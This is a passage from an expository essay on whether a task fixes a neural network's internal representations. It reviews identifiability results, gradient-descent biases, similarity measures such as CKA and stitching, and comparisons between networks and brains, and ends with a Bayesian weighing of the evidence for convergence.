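This is because improbable answers barely affect the divergence, while the proof above uses them as much as any others. Suppose one network is given a photograph of a truck and assigns probabilities of 0.999 to "truck", 0.0009 to "car" and 0.0001 to "horse", and another network swaps the last two probabilities. The divergence between them is less than 0.002. But the log ratio of car to horse is 2.2 in the first network and −2.2 in the second, and such log ratios determine where the photograph must lie in a network's representation space.

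Nielsen and colleagues turn this into a construction. In the simplest version, the answers' vectors point in different directions around a circle, and each input lies closest to the direction of its own answer. A second network has the same answers in a different order around the circle. As the answers' vectors get longer, both networks become nearly certain of the same answers, so the divergence shrinks. The inputs stay where they were. The researchers simulated such a pair:

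| Length of the answers' vectors | KL divergence | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

Two classifiers can therefore both come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible training error on data with one correct label per input and still have representations that are unrelated in this sense.

Nielsen and colleagues trained ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 with a last layer of only two units, so that the whole representation could be plotted. Pictures with the same label formed clusters, and trucks were always next to cars. But in one network the trucks lay between cars and ships, and in another between cars and horses. The two networks had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but a mean canonical correlation of only 0.55. The pair shows that equal performance doesn't guarantee equal representations, but the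 KL divergence between the networks was about 1.1, too large for their outputs to count as nearly equal. Two units are also very few for ten labels, and a wider layer might not restrict which clusters can be neighbours in the same way.

The researchers also found a measure of closeness that does guarantee similar representations when it is small enough. It compares the logarithms of the probabilities, rescaled by how much they vary, and takes the worst case over answers and inputs, so an improbable answer counts as much as a probable one. If two networks are within $\varepsilon$ of each other on this measure, the dissimilarity of their representations is at most $2M\varepsilon$, where $M$ is the number of units in the layer and a dissimilarity of 0 means the representations match after rotation and rescaling of the coordinates. Dissimilarity effectively can't exceed 1, so the bound is informative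 only when $\varepsilon<1/(2M)$, or $\varepsilon<0.0005$ for a layer of 1,000 units. The two CIFAR-10 networks were about 1.55 apart on this measure.

In practice, networks with close outputs may have more similar representations than the bound guarantees. Nielsen and colleagues trained 20 networks at each of five widths, from 16 to 256 units, on an artificial task of classifying points in a plane, and kept those with over 90 per cent accuracy. Wider networks had closer outputs on the new measure and more similar representations. This fits the capacity hypothesis of Huh and colleagues, but it also means that similarity changed with width while the task stayed the same.

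### An invertible matrix between two layers

Earlier layers have still more freedom, because later layers can compensate for what they do. The clearest case is a network with two layers and no nonlinear rule, which computes $\hat y=W_2W_1x$ and represents the input as $h=W_1x$. As noted earlier, an invertible matrix and its inverse cancel when inserted between two layers, so the representation can become $Qh$ while every output stays the same:

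$$W_2W_1=(W_2Q^{-1})(QW_1).$$

Three networks can all copy two numbers perfectly but represent the same inputs at different relative distances. In the first, $W_1$ and $W_2$ both equal the identity matrix, so the network represents the inputs a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (1, 1) as themselves, and c is equally far from a and b. In the second, $Q$ multiplies the first coordinate by 10. The representations become (10, 0), (0, 1) and (10, 1), and c is ten times as far from b as from a. In the third, $Q$ multiplies the second coordinate by 10 instead, and c is ten times as far from a as from b.

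Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out every optimal solution for such networks, including those that $Q$ alone doesn't reach. The hidden layer may also carry information about the input that the task doesn't need, as long as the next layer cancels it. In one example, a network learns where items belong in a hierarchy. The researchers chose weights that solve the task perfectly and arrange the items in the hidden layer in the shape of an elephant. We can learn nothing about the hierarchy from the resulting table of similarities.

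They then asked which extra demands would make the similarity table unique:

| Extra demand on an optimal network | Is the similarity table unique? |
|---|---|
| Low error on a second dataset | No |
| Robustness to noise in the inputs | No |
| Robustness to noise in the weights | Yes |
| Smallest sum of squared weights | Yes |

Noise in the inputs doesn't help because its effect depends only on the product $W_2W_1$, which $Q$ leaves unchanged. Noise in the weights acts on each layer separately. The representation multiplies any error in $W_2$, and $W_2$ multiplies any error in $W_1$, so the expected damage grows with

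$$\|W_1X\|_F^2+\|W_2\|_F^2,$$

where $X$ holds the inputs. Stretching the representation increases the first term and shrinks the second, and only one balance minimizes the sum, apart from rotations. The demand for small weights works in much the same way. In the copying example, the squared weights add up to 4 for the original network and to about 102 for either stretched one.

Requiring robustness to weight noise doesn't generally lead to the same representation as requiring small weights. The two representations match if the inputs are *whitened*, meaning that they vary equally and independently in all directions. Otherwise, robustness to weight noise gives a similarity table that reflects the hierarchy, while small weights give one that mixes the hierarchy with the statistics of the inputs. So which representation the task determines depends on what else the network has to do well.

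How much this matters depends partly on the choice of measure. The three copying networks are linearly equivalent, so a reader who thinks that stretching doesn't matter could call their representations the same. But that argument doesn't apply to the solutions that carry extra information, because no linear map can recover that information from a network that discards it. Braun and colleagues found that these solutions also make it less reliable to infer similar functions from similar representations. How well linear regression predicted one network's activity from another's depended more on the type of solution than on whether the two networks computed the same function.

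They extended the argument to nonlinear networks with a classifier of handwritten digits. After ordinary training, they adjusted its weights until the activity for 1,024 training pictures formed an image of two elephants, without changing the predicted label for any picture in the training set. They could also scramble the similarity table without changing the outputs at all, for instance by adding units that no later layer uses. Noise in the weights mostly harmed the altered networks more than the originals, as the linear theory would suggest.

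### What gradient descent selects

Researchers don't normally train networks to have contrived representations, so the solutions that training reaches matter more than those that are merely possible. In *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, Ziyin and Chuang (2025) describe a case in which most optimal solutions don't have matching representations, but training favours the ones that do.

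They studied linear networks of any depth, set between two fixed invertible matrices that stand for the rest of a larger network:

$$f(x)=M^{O}W_D\cdots W_1M^{I}x .$$

Two such networks may have different depths, widths and fixed matrices. One receives the data as $Z_Ax$ and the other as $Z_Bx$, which is a simple model of two modalities. As in the two-layer case, one can insert a matrix and its inverse between any two layers, so almost all pairs of optimal solutions have different representations.

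Researchers usually train networks with *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), which repeatedly takes a few random examples and moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the error on them. The *gradient* $\nabla\ell$ gives this direction and how steep the error is. Because the steps are finite and the examples random, SGD behaves approximately as if it were minimizing

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell]+\eta\,\mathbb{E}\|\nabla\ell\|^2,$$

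where $\ell$ is the error on one example and $\eta$ is the step size. Among solutions with equal error, it therefore prefers those with small gradients.

This breaks the tie. Suppose we multiply one unit's incoming weights by $q$ and divide its outgoing weights by $q$. The outputs stay the same, but the squared gradients for these weights change from $a+b$ to

$$\frac{a}{q^2}+b\,q^2,$$

which is smallest when $q^4=a/b$. The same reasoning applies to every other way of inserting a matrix and its inverse. Ziyin and Chuang combine the resulting conditions and find that the fixed matrices and the two views of the data drop out of the solution. Every layer of one network then matches every layer of the other, up to rotation and scale, which corresponds to a CKA of 1.

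The proof concerns the minimum of this approximate objective as the step size approaches zero, and doesn't establish that SGD always reaches that minimum. Ziyin and Chuang list six ways the match can break. If training follows the average gradient in infinitely small steps, the result depends on the starting weights. The match is imperfect if the two networks' data contain different extra features, or if one network gets stuck before reaching an optimum. Very steep solutions may be unreachable because SGD with finite steps can't settle on them.

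A penalty on large weights also stops the representations from matching when the networks see different views of the data. This is consistent with the analysis by Braun and colleagues, in which small weights made the representation unique. That unique representation depends on the inputs, so two networks with different views get different representations.

The sixth way is to transform the target outputs. Re-encoding the answers changes the representation even if the new code contains the same information, whereas changing the view of the input does not. Ziyin and Chuang note that nobody has yet tested this prediction. If it is correct, the representation in this model depends on the task, as the contrast half of the test requires, but also on an incidental detail, the format of the answers.

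Ziyin and Chuang argue that their mechanism differs from the three that Huh and colleagues proposed, because it doesn't involve varied tasks and the competing solutions all compute the same function and are equally simple. But a preference for small gradients is arguably a kind of simplicity bias, applied to the weights instead of the function. Either way, the training method determines which solution the network learns, because solutions with different representations perform the task equally well.

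The model also differs importantly from real networks, since it predicts that all the layers within a network match each other and that the middle ones do little except rotate their input. In real image classifiers, layers differ enough that Kornblith and colleagues could match them by depth almost perfectly.

### Two ways to draw a skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two training methods using networks that each draw one picture. A network receives a pixel's horizontal and vertical position and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Researchers can inspect everything the network does, because the picture shows its output for every input and each hidden unit's activity can also be displayed as a picture.

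One set of networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked from 15 at a time. An evolutionary algorithm altered the weights and connections of the networks behind the chosen pictures to produce the next generation. Users didn't have to aim for a particular picture, but they eventually arrived at a skull. Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network in ordinary layers without changing its computation. They then used SGD to train a network with the same layers, starting from new random weights, to reproduce the skull, and its picture is effectively identical to the original.

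In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to the outline, the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, the units show irregular patches, and the two sides become symmetric only at the output. Kumar and colleagues call the evolved network's organization a *unified factored representation* and the trained network's a *fractured entangled representation*. They found the same contrast for other pictures, including a butterfly. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) describes the trained network's activity patterns for the butterfly as asymmetric, full of fine detail and unrelated to the butterfly's main structures.

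Changing one weight at a time gives a second kind of evidence. In the evolved network, changing a single weight may open the skull's mouth or make it wink, whereas in the trained network it distorts the picture in ways with no obvious meaning. The researchers chose which examples to show, but they published the full set.

One objection is that the trained network might contain the same tidy features along different axes, like network B in the four-property example. Kumar and colleagues think this unlikely, because many of its units show fine patterns that don't resemble any part of a skull. They also found the same contrast when they looked at the principal components and when they changed weights along random directions instead of one by one. This answers the objection fairly well, although what looks orderly is still judged by eye.

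The linear identifiability theorem does not cover this case, because the networks output three numbers per pixel rather than probabilities for thousands of answers, and the differences extend through all the hidden layers.

Kumar and colleagues suspect that the order of learning matters most. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th iterations, long before anything looked like a skull, and later generations built on it. The SGD network was trained on the final image from the start. SGD itself may not be the cause, since Woolley and Stanley found in 2011 that evolution also produces bloated networks when it has to reproduce a given Picbreeder image. On this account, two learners can end with the same behaviour but different representations because they learned in a different order. However, the comparison doesn't show that two networks trained with SGD differ much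 from each other, since both could be fractured in similar ways.

### Scores that agree for the wrong reason

If networks can hold different information while producing the same outputs, a similarity score should ideally detect the difference. Smith, Mannering and Marcu argue in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (2025) that stitching may fail to do so, because it can succeed between networks that use different information.

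Suppose every circle in the training pictures is red and every square is blue. One network separates them by colour and the other by shape. A stitching map that turns the first network's "red" into the second network's "circle" gives a hybrid that classifies every such picture correctly. Given a blue circle, the second network would call it a circle, but the hybrid would call it a square. Test pictures usually come from the same source as the training pictures, so they would include no blue circles and would not reveal this difference.

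*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* likewise warns that maps trained only to produce the right outputs can be too lenient a test of similarity, because they can exploit irregularities in how the networks reach their decisions. It proposes a stricter objective that trains the hybrid to match the second network's activity in every layer from the join to the second-to-last. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) uses the similarity of the two networks' kernels to bound a hybrid's error. Similar kernels therefore give some assurance that stitching will work, but one cannot infer similar kernels from successful stitching.

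Scores based on geometry have a different weakness. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), Lampinen and colleagues studied networks that compute several features of the same input. Some features took up much more of the activity than others for reasons unrelated to their use. According to the summary in *Representation biases* (2025), simple features dominate complex ones, common features dominate rare ones, and features learned first tend to dominate later ones. Training a network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap, but learning order didn't explain all of it.

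A small calculation shows what this does to CKA. Let two networks each have one unit for an easy feature, with a variance of 9, and one for a hard feature, with a variance of 1. Suppose that they share the easy feature but their hard features are completely unrelated. Their CKA is

$$\frac{9^2}{9^2+1^2}=\frac{81}{82}\approx0.99 .$$

Suppose instead that both networks compute the same two features, but the variances are swapped in the second network. Each feature's covariance between the networks is then 3, and the CKA is $(3^2+3^2)/82$, or about 0.22. This is far lower than the 0.99 for the previous pair, even though those networks differ in half of what they compute.

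*Representation biases* adds that the natural encodings of a linear feature are all equivalent, but a complex feature may have several that no linear map connects. Networks would then be most likely to differ in the features that contribute least to the score. Fel and colleagues found similar biases in larger models with more natural data, so the problem isn't confined to artificial tasks.

### Would a larger task remove the freedom?

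A supporter of convergence can reply that these examples are too small. A single skull constrains a network very little, and if harder tasks leave fewer solutions, that freedom should shrink as the task gets harder. Kumar and colleagues accept that this is possible but leave it for others to test. A network that had to draw two, eight or a trillion skulls might at some point reorganize itself to represent their symmetry, or it might become more fractured while its error fell.

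The evidence cited for large models is mostly behavioural. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in three out of three trials, but got the total wrong in all three trials with chickens, ducks and geese. One interpretation is that it had separate procedures for the same operation. GPT-4 answered correctly whatever the objects, which might mean that it had a single procedure or enough separate ones. Such tests are weak evidence about representations in either case, since a model with a single procedure for addition could still fail to apply it to some objects.

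The board game Othello provides a more direct example, because researchers examined the network itself. A transformer trained to predict legal moves from a very large set of artificial games did represent the state of the board. But a 2024 analysis found that it updated this state with many narrow rules, some of which applied only to particular squares, instead of the few general rules a person would learn. The network hadn't learned the game's simple, exact rules in their general form, even though the task had far more examples than the skull image has pixels.

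Braun and colleagues had to search for the elephants deliberately, whereas the digit classifier's representation reflected its task before they altered it. Their result therefore doesn't imply that ordinary networks will have arbitrary representations, and they suggest that gradient descent tends to favour the better-behaved solutions. If this explains why networks have similar representations, we have to give up part of the original claim, because the similarity depends on a tendency they share as well as on the task. Braun and colleagues reach the same conclusion, and call this tendency an inductive bias rather than a general principle.

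## What the networks share besides the task

Networks with similar representations usually share more than a task. Researchers often train them on overlapping data, using similar architectures and related *optimisers*, the methods that adjust a network's weights. The researchers also have similar aims and use similar hardware, and people wrote or selected most of the data. Any of these factors could make two networks' representations similar even if the task had many good solutions.

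The constancy and contrast tests can separate these causes from the task only if an experiment changes one thing at a time. Many comparisons so far used finished models that differ in several ways at once, so a small controlled experiment can be more informative here than a large survey.

### Training data

Suppose we split a large collection of photographs into two halves with no picture in common and train a network on each. If the networks still form similar representations, the similarity doesn't depend on training them on the same pictures. But it might arise because people tend to photograph the same things in the same way. To test that, we would need collections from different sources.

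Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) came close to this second experiment in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*. They trained three networks of the same design on 10 million images each, using ordinary photographs for one, satellite images for another and microscope pictures of cells for the third. All three were trained with DINOv3, which needs no labels, so the objective could stay the same.

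The researchers compared each network with human brains, not with the other two networks. They used fMRI recordings, which track blood flow as a sign of neural activity, from eight people who had each looked at 10,000 photographs. For each small volume of brain, or *voxel*, they fitted a linear map from the network's activity to the voxel's activity and tested it on photographs left out of the fit. The *encoding score* is the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

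Training raised the score for every kind of image, so some of what a network learns from images of cells or satellite images also helps to predict how a brain responds to a street scene. But the network trained on ordinary photographs scored highest, even in V1, the first visual area of the cortex. Since the architecture, objective and amount of data were the same, the difference comes from the kind of data. A supporter of the Platonic hypothesis could reply that satellites and microscopes show different parts of the world, and that we shouldn't expect networks to converge until they have been trained on the same parts.

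Raugel and colleagues also varied size and training length. Among four networks trained on the same 1.7 billion photographs, the average score rose from 0.096 for the smallest, with 21 million weights, to 0.107 for the largest, with 1.1 billion. Making the network about 50 times larger improved the score by about 11 per cent. Training raised the score of a network with 7 billion weights far more, from 0.03 to 0.09. That final score is lower than those of the four smaller networks, so the two sets of figures may not be directly comparable.

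Researchers who use labelled images have trouble changing the data without changing the task. *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity* compares networks with the same architecture trained to classify objects, scenes or faces. The networks trained on varied objects or scenes predicted brain responses better than the one trained on faces. The difference might come from the more varied pictures or from the different distinctions the networks were trained to make.

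### Architecture

A direct test of architecture would train many designs on the same task with the same data. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, analysed 19 networks of this kind, including convolutional networks and transformers, all of which classified ImageNet photographs. They broke each layer's activity into principal components and asked how well the other networks could predict each one. If $r_{d,j}$ is the correlation between component $d$ and the best linear prediction of it from network $j$, the component's universality is

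$$U_d=\operatorname{median}(r_{d,1},\dots,r_{d,m}).$$

A component scores 1 if every other network can predict it perfectly, and about 0 if it appears in only one network. Most of the 149,743 components scored near 0, but a small group scored close to 1. Chen and Bonner found the same pattern among 20 networks that differed only in their starting weights.

A further comparison used nine networks with the same architecture but different training tasks, such as naming objects, judging how far an image had been rotated and solving jigsaw puzzles. Again, most components were specific to one network and a few were universal.

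The universal components show constancy because they persist when the architecture changes, but they fail the contrast half of the test because they also persist when the task changes. They most likely reflect regularities in natural images. Chen and Bonner also favour this explanation, although none of these comparisons isolates the effect of the training images. The large number of idiosyncratic components is harder to interpret, because a count gives small and large components equal weight, and most of the components may account for only a little of the activity.

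Learning seems to make different architectures more alike. In a later version of their study, *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and DINOv3* (2026), Raugel and colleagues added seven models of various designs. The trained models had similar brain-match scores, while the untrained models' scores varied more. If architecture alone produced the match, training should make less difference.

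Architecture still influences at least one property of the representations networks learn. Evarts, Cain and colleagues (2026), in *Inductive bias influences the spatial scale of biological features learned from images*, trained three kinds of network from scratch on biological images: convolutional networks, transformers and Fourier neural operators, which process an image as a combination of waves. The architecture influenced whether the networks learned finer or coarser features.

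### Training objective

The cleanest test of the objective involves three copies of AlexNet, which *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system* compares with the visual cortex of mice. All three learned from ImageNet:

- One learned by a contrastive method, which trains a network to recognize altered versions of the same picture, for instance after cropping or a change of colour.
- One learned to name the object in each picture, with only a few such alterations.
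- One learned to name the object, with all the alterations that the contrastive network received.

The contrastive network predicted the mouse neurons better than the ordinary classifier. Training the classifier on the altered pictures as well didn't close the gap, so the advantage came from the contrastive objective.

Experiments with primates also suggest that the task is partly responsible. V1 is an earlier area of the visual cortex than V4, so one would expect V4 to match a later layer of a network than V1 does. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* reports this order for most of the tasks it compares. But the same layer matched both areas best in an untrained network of the same architecture, and in networks trained to detect edges, solve jigsaws or find vanishing points. The order therefore depended on what the network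 had learned to do.

*A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain* describes a smaller change in training. A standard ImageNet network had a correlation of 0.08 with the front part of a high-level visual region in people. The correlation was 0.18 after further training biased towards animals, and 0.11 after training biased towards objects. In the back part of that region, the animal bias had no such advantage over the object bias. These correlations are all low, so the experiment is better evidence that training shifts the representation than that any of these networks works like the brain.

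Ciernik and colleagues (2024), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, asked a different question, namely whether models that are alike on one set of images are also alike on another. They took 64 vision models and 23 image datasets and proceeded in three steps:

1. For each dataset, compute the CKA score of every pair of models.
2. For two datasets, such as flowers and medical slides, correlate the two lists of scores.
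3. Repeat this for every pair of datasets, and for subgroups of models.

A high correlation means that the pairs of models that are most alike on flowers are also most alike on medical slides. The correlation averaged 0.76 but varied considerably. Results were most consistent for self-supervised models and least consistent for comparisons between classifiers and models trained on captioned images. Whether a model was a transformer or a convolutional network made little difference, and size mattered less than the training objective.

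This is evidence that the objective matters, but it is weaker than the evidence from the mouse experiment. Ciernik and colleagues used existing models, in which particular objectives were often paired with particular datasets. Only models trained with captions had learned from the very largest datasets, and all the models trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, were classifiers. The measure also shows whether similarity carries over between datasets, not how similar the models are. The models trained with captions were the most alike, whatever their architecture.

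Ciernik and colleagues compared models' representational similarity with their accuracy, and the results fit poorly with the idea that broad tasks allow few solutions. On ImageNet, which covers a thousand kinds of object, many pairs of accurate models had dissimilar representations. On datasets limited to one domain, such as flowers, pairs of accurate models nearly always had similar representations. The researchers suggest that varied photographs contain more background clues, which allow more ways to get the right answer. They conclude that the Platonic hypothesis may hold for some datasets and not for others.

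Objective and architecture can also act together. *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (2026) compares the layers within each network. In DINOv3 transformers, the similarity between layers decreases smoothly as they get farther apart. The pattern is much rougher in large ConvNeXt networks, which are convolutional. Training a ConvNeXt with the DINOv3 objective made the pattern markedly smoother, but still not as smooth as in the transformers. The objective and the architecture therefore each seem to account for part of the difference, although the training data may also have differed and played a role.

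### Optimisers

Almost every network in these studies learned by some form of gradient descent. To separate its effect from the task's, one could train the same architecture on the same examples with a method that doesn't follow gradients, and compare the representations.

The closest comparison is between Kumar and colleagues' evolved and trained skull networks. We can't attribute their different representations to the learning method alone, because the two networks also learned in a different order.

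More ordinary changes to the optimiser seem to matter less. *Representation biases* reports that networks generally still give simple features too much of their activity when researchers change the optimiser or add common safeguards against overfitting. This may only show that the usual optimisers are closely related. Ziyin and Chuang showed that in linear networks, the randomness of gradient descent can select matching representations from many equally good ones. A preference shared by all the usual optimisers could therefore look like an effect of the task.

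### Shared aims, shared hardware and human data

Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers may have made their models more alike. Many researchers want systems that reason or perform as people do, and so may favour designs with human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. They also cite Sara Hooker's idea of a "hardware lottery", that a design may succeed because it suits the available chips. If transformers spread partly because they run fast on graphics processors, a survey of successful models will contain many transformers whatever the task requires.

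One could test this by having a computer search for architectures on several very different kinds of hardware, judging each architecture only by its performance on the task. None of the experiments above did so. Evarts and colleagues did test Fourier operators, an uncommon choice for biological images, and their results are part of the evidence that design affects what a network learns.

Human selection of the data needs a separate test. Photographers choose interesting objects, center them and wait for good light, and a network may learn these habits along with the objects. *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective* (2024) describes networks that learned broadly useful representations from a sample of one child's visual experience, without strong built-in assumptions. The results were very consistent for two other children. Learning useful representations therefore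 does not require carefully composed photographs. A more direct test would measure how closely such networks resemble ones trained on photographs from the web.

Text is a harder case because people wrote nearly all of it. A language model might resemble a human brain partly because it has learned to imitate what human brains produce.

### Brains as a more independent case

Brains share fewer of these causes with artificial networks, because they weren't designed for graphics processors or trained on ImageNet. The comparison became prominent in 2014, when Yamins and colleagues found that networks that recognized objects more accurately also tended to be better at predicting neural activity in the higher visual cortex of monkeys. The networks weren't trained to predict this activity. Huh and colleagues suggest that brains and networks may resemble each other because they face similar tasks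 and data.

Others put less weight on the particular task. According to Huh and colleagues, Antonello and Huth proposed in 2024 that a representation's generality explains its match to the brain better than its training task does. Conwell and colleagues found in 2022 that training data play a large part in that match.

The results of Chen and Bonner favour the more general explanation. They used fMRI recordings of eight people looking at 872 images to predict each component of a network's activity. The components that were most universal among the networks were also the easiest to predict from the brain:

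| What differed between the networks | Correlation between universality and brain similarity | After allowing for the size rank of the components |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Architecture | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Task | 0.68 | 0.32 |

Part of the relationship exists because large components are easier to find in any system, as the last column shows, but this doesn't explain all of it. Hardly any of the components that matched the brain appeared only in networks with a particular architecture or task. Untrained networks also shared components, because photographs produce regular patterns even in random filters, but those components matched the brain much less well. Networks therefore learn most of the components they share with brains, even when they are trained on different tasks.

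Chen and Bonner's comparison of networks with the brain is some of the best evidence for convergence beyond artificial networks, but it concerns a small part of the representation. They reduced each network to fewer than ten of its most universal components with little effect on its similarity to the brain. An ordinary brain score is therefore weak evidence about the rest of the network. Brain scans are also coarse and noisy, so people and networks may share smaller components that the method can't detect.

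In 2024, Hosseini and colleagues studied the same question by selecting sentences and images on which models agreed or disagreed. They found that the models matched brain activity better on the inputs where they agreed. However, *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses* found that some models of sound do not.

For language, López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 fMRI studies published since 2023. They reasoned that if better models approach a representation that the brain shares, larger models and models trained on more tasks or more modalities should match the brain better. They judged that the studies generally supported all three predictions, but their assessment was qualitative and the studies used different methods.

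Whether larger language models match the brain better is disputed. Antonello and colleagues found that the match improved with the logarithm of a model's size. But larger models also have longer vectors, which give a linear regression more variables to fit, and 22 of the 25 studies relied on predicting brain activity from a model's activity. When Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same architecture and width, the advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed, much as null calibration weakened the trend in CKA between image and text models. Hosseini and colleagues found that training on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a developing child, was enough for a nearly maximal match. Models trained on billions of words predicted text better but didn't match the brain much better.

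Training on more tasks gave mixed results too. Aw and colleagues found that training models to follow many kinds of instruction improved the match by 6 per cent on average, but Gao and colleagues found no significant benefit when they compared models of equal size. López-Cardona and colleagues consider the evidence for multimodal training more reliable, though Small and colleagues found an advantage in language and social regions but not in visual ones.

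Conwell, McMahon and colleagues found in *Monkey See, Model Knew* that vision models and language models predicted activity in the visual cortex of macaques in much the same pattern as in people. Macaques have no language, so the match can't depend on the brain having learned language. It could come from regularities in the world that both sight and text reflect, as the Platonic hypothesis suggests. But a linear map with many inputs may need only broad categories to make such predictions, and image and text models already agree on those.

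### Different inputs that a network treats as the same

All these comparisons use natural images, sounds or sentences, and two systems that agree on such inputs may disagree on others. Researchers can use *metamers*, physically different inputs that a system processes as equivalent, to look for such disagreement. The *MAME* method uses human feedback to find metamers, as clues to what a system is sensitive to. In the earlier example of red circles and blue squares, a red square is a metamer of a red circle for the network that uses colour, but not for the one that uses shape.

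In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) created metamers for models of vision and hearing. They recorded the activity that a natural picture or sound produced at one stage of a model, then adjusted another input until it produced the same activity there. If the model ignored the same differences as people, people should have recognized the new input as the same thing.

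People often couldn't recognize metamers made from late stages of the models at all. Changing the models made their metamers easier to recognize but didn't remove the discrepancy. Other models often failed to recognize the metamers too, and people generally had trouble with the same ones that other models did. This suggests that each model ignores some differences that other models don't, in addition to those the task allows it to ignore.

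A model's score on standard comparisons with the brain poorly predicted how recognizable its metamers were. A model can score well and still have unrecognizable metamers, because the score measures agreement on natural inputs, whereas a metamer can be an input that would never occur in nature. But if the task determined the whole computation, models that performed it well should treat the same inputs as equivalent. One could save the claim by limiting the task to natural inputs, but it would then predict nothing about unusual ones.

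### Grid cells

*Grid cells* are neurons in rats and other mammals that become active when the animal reaches any of a set of regularly spaced places, which form a triangular pattern across the floor. Several teams trained recurrent networks to track an animal's position from its speed and direction, and found units with similar patterns. This looked like a case of a task determining its solution, since the brain and the networks seemed to have developed the same unusual code for the same problem.

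In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete challenged the idea that training a network to navigate is enough to produce grid-like units. They trained thousands of networks with different settings and found that networks could learn to track position without developing such units. Grid-like units appeared only under particular design choices, especially in how the researchers encoded the position that the network had to report, so the design explains much of why they appeared.

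Sorscher and colleagues replied that grid-like units appear reliably under the conditions their earlier theory predicts, and don't appear where it predicts they won't. This makes the result less fragile than it first seemed, but navigation alone still doesn't explain it, because those conditions include how the target outputs are encoded. Ziyin and Chuang's analysis of linear networks likewise predicts that re-encoding the target outputs changes the representation. If the encoding counts as part of the task, then the task includes a choice the researchers made, and they would need independent evidence that the brain faces the same version of the task.

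### What has been varied

The table sorts the main experiments by what changed and what stayed the same. The last five rows describe combinations that none of these studies tested.

| What varied | What stayed fixed | Result | What the result credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture (Chen and Bonner) | Task, images | A few components shared by all | Task or data |
| Task (Chen and Bonner) | Architecture | A few components shared by all | Probably data |
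| Objective (*Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system*) | Architecture, images | Contrastive network closer to mouse brain | Task, if it includes the objective |
| Kind of image (Raugel and colleagues) | Architecture, objective, number of images | Ordinary photographs give best match to human brain | Data |
| Size (Raugel and colleagues) | Objective, images | Slightly better match in larger networks | Design |
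| Architecture (Evarts and colleagues) | Biological images | Features of different spatial scale | Design |
| Learning method and history (Kumar and colleagues) | Picture, layers | Very different representations | Learning method or order of learning |
| Encoding of position (Schaeffer and colleagues) | Navigation task | Grid-like units appear or disappear | Design |
| Photographs from one source, with no overlap | Architecture, objective | Not tested here | – |
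| Gradient descent or another method, with the same learning history | Task, data, architecture | Not tested here | – |
| Hardware used in the search for architectures | Task, data | Not tested here | – |
| Architecture, data source and learning method together | Task | Not tested here | – |
| Task alone, with data that people neither wrote nor selected | Architecture, data, learning method | Not tested here | – |

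## How far convergence supports the claim that the problem fixes the computation

Researchers have not yet varied architecture, data and learning method together, so the convergence they observe still has several possible causes. It supports the claim that a task fixes its solution only to the extent that it is more likely under that claim than under explanations based on shared data, shared design or faulty measurement.

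### Weighing the task against its rivals

Let $T$ be the hypothesis that the task fixes the representation, $\neg T$ its denial, and $E$ the finding that two networks have similar representations. Bayes' rule says how the finding should change the odds:

$$\frac{P(T\mid E)}{P(\neg T\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid T)}{P(E\mid \neg T)}\times\frac{P(T)}{P(\neg T)} .$$

The fraction after the equals sign is the *likelihood ratio*. If it is 1, the finding leaves the odds where they were, however striking it looks. Its denominator is an average over everything that could make networks similar if $T$ were false:

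$$P(E\mid\neg T)=\sum_r P(r\mid\neg T)\,P(E\mid r),$$

where $r$ runs over the rival explanations.

Some invented numbers show how much independence matters. Suppose two networks share an architecture and training data. The probability that they turn out similar might be 0.9 if $T$ is true and still 0.6 if $T$ is false, because the shared design and data push them the same way. For two networks from independent lineages, with different designs, data and learning methods, the probability might be slightly lower if $T$ is true (0.8), since different sensors add different noise, but much lower if $T$ is false (0.1).

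| Networks compared (invented numbers) | Chance of a match if $T$ is true | Chance of a match if $T$ is false | Ratio after a match | Ratio after a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Independent lineages | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 0.22 |

Someone who starts with even odds will be 60 per cent confident in $T$ after a match between similar networks and 89 per cent confident after a match between independent ones.

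The last column also matters because, with these numbers, a mismatch between similar networks divides the odds by 4, while a match multiplies them by only 1.5. Failures to converge among near-identical networks are therefore quite informative. The networks that Chughtai and colleagues trained shared a task and a design but learned different group representations, which is good evidence that the task doesn't fix the solution at that level of detail.

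Further matches of the same kind add less evidence than the first. Suppose that, if $T$ is false, there is a two-thirds chance that the shared data make any two such networks match nine times in ten, and a one-third chance that they never match. A single match then has a probability of 2/3 × 0.9 = 0.6, as before. Ten matches have a probability of $0.9^{10}$ if $T$ is true and $2/3\times0.9^{10}$ if it is false, so the ratio is still 1.5. If the ten matches had been independent evidence, the ratio would have been $1.5^{10}$, or about 58.

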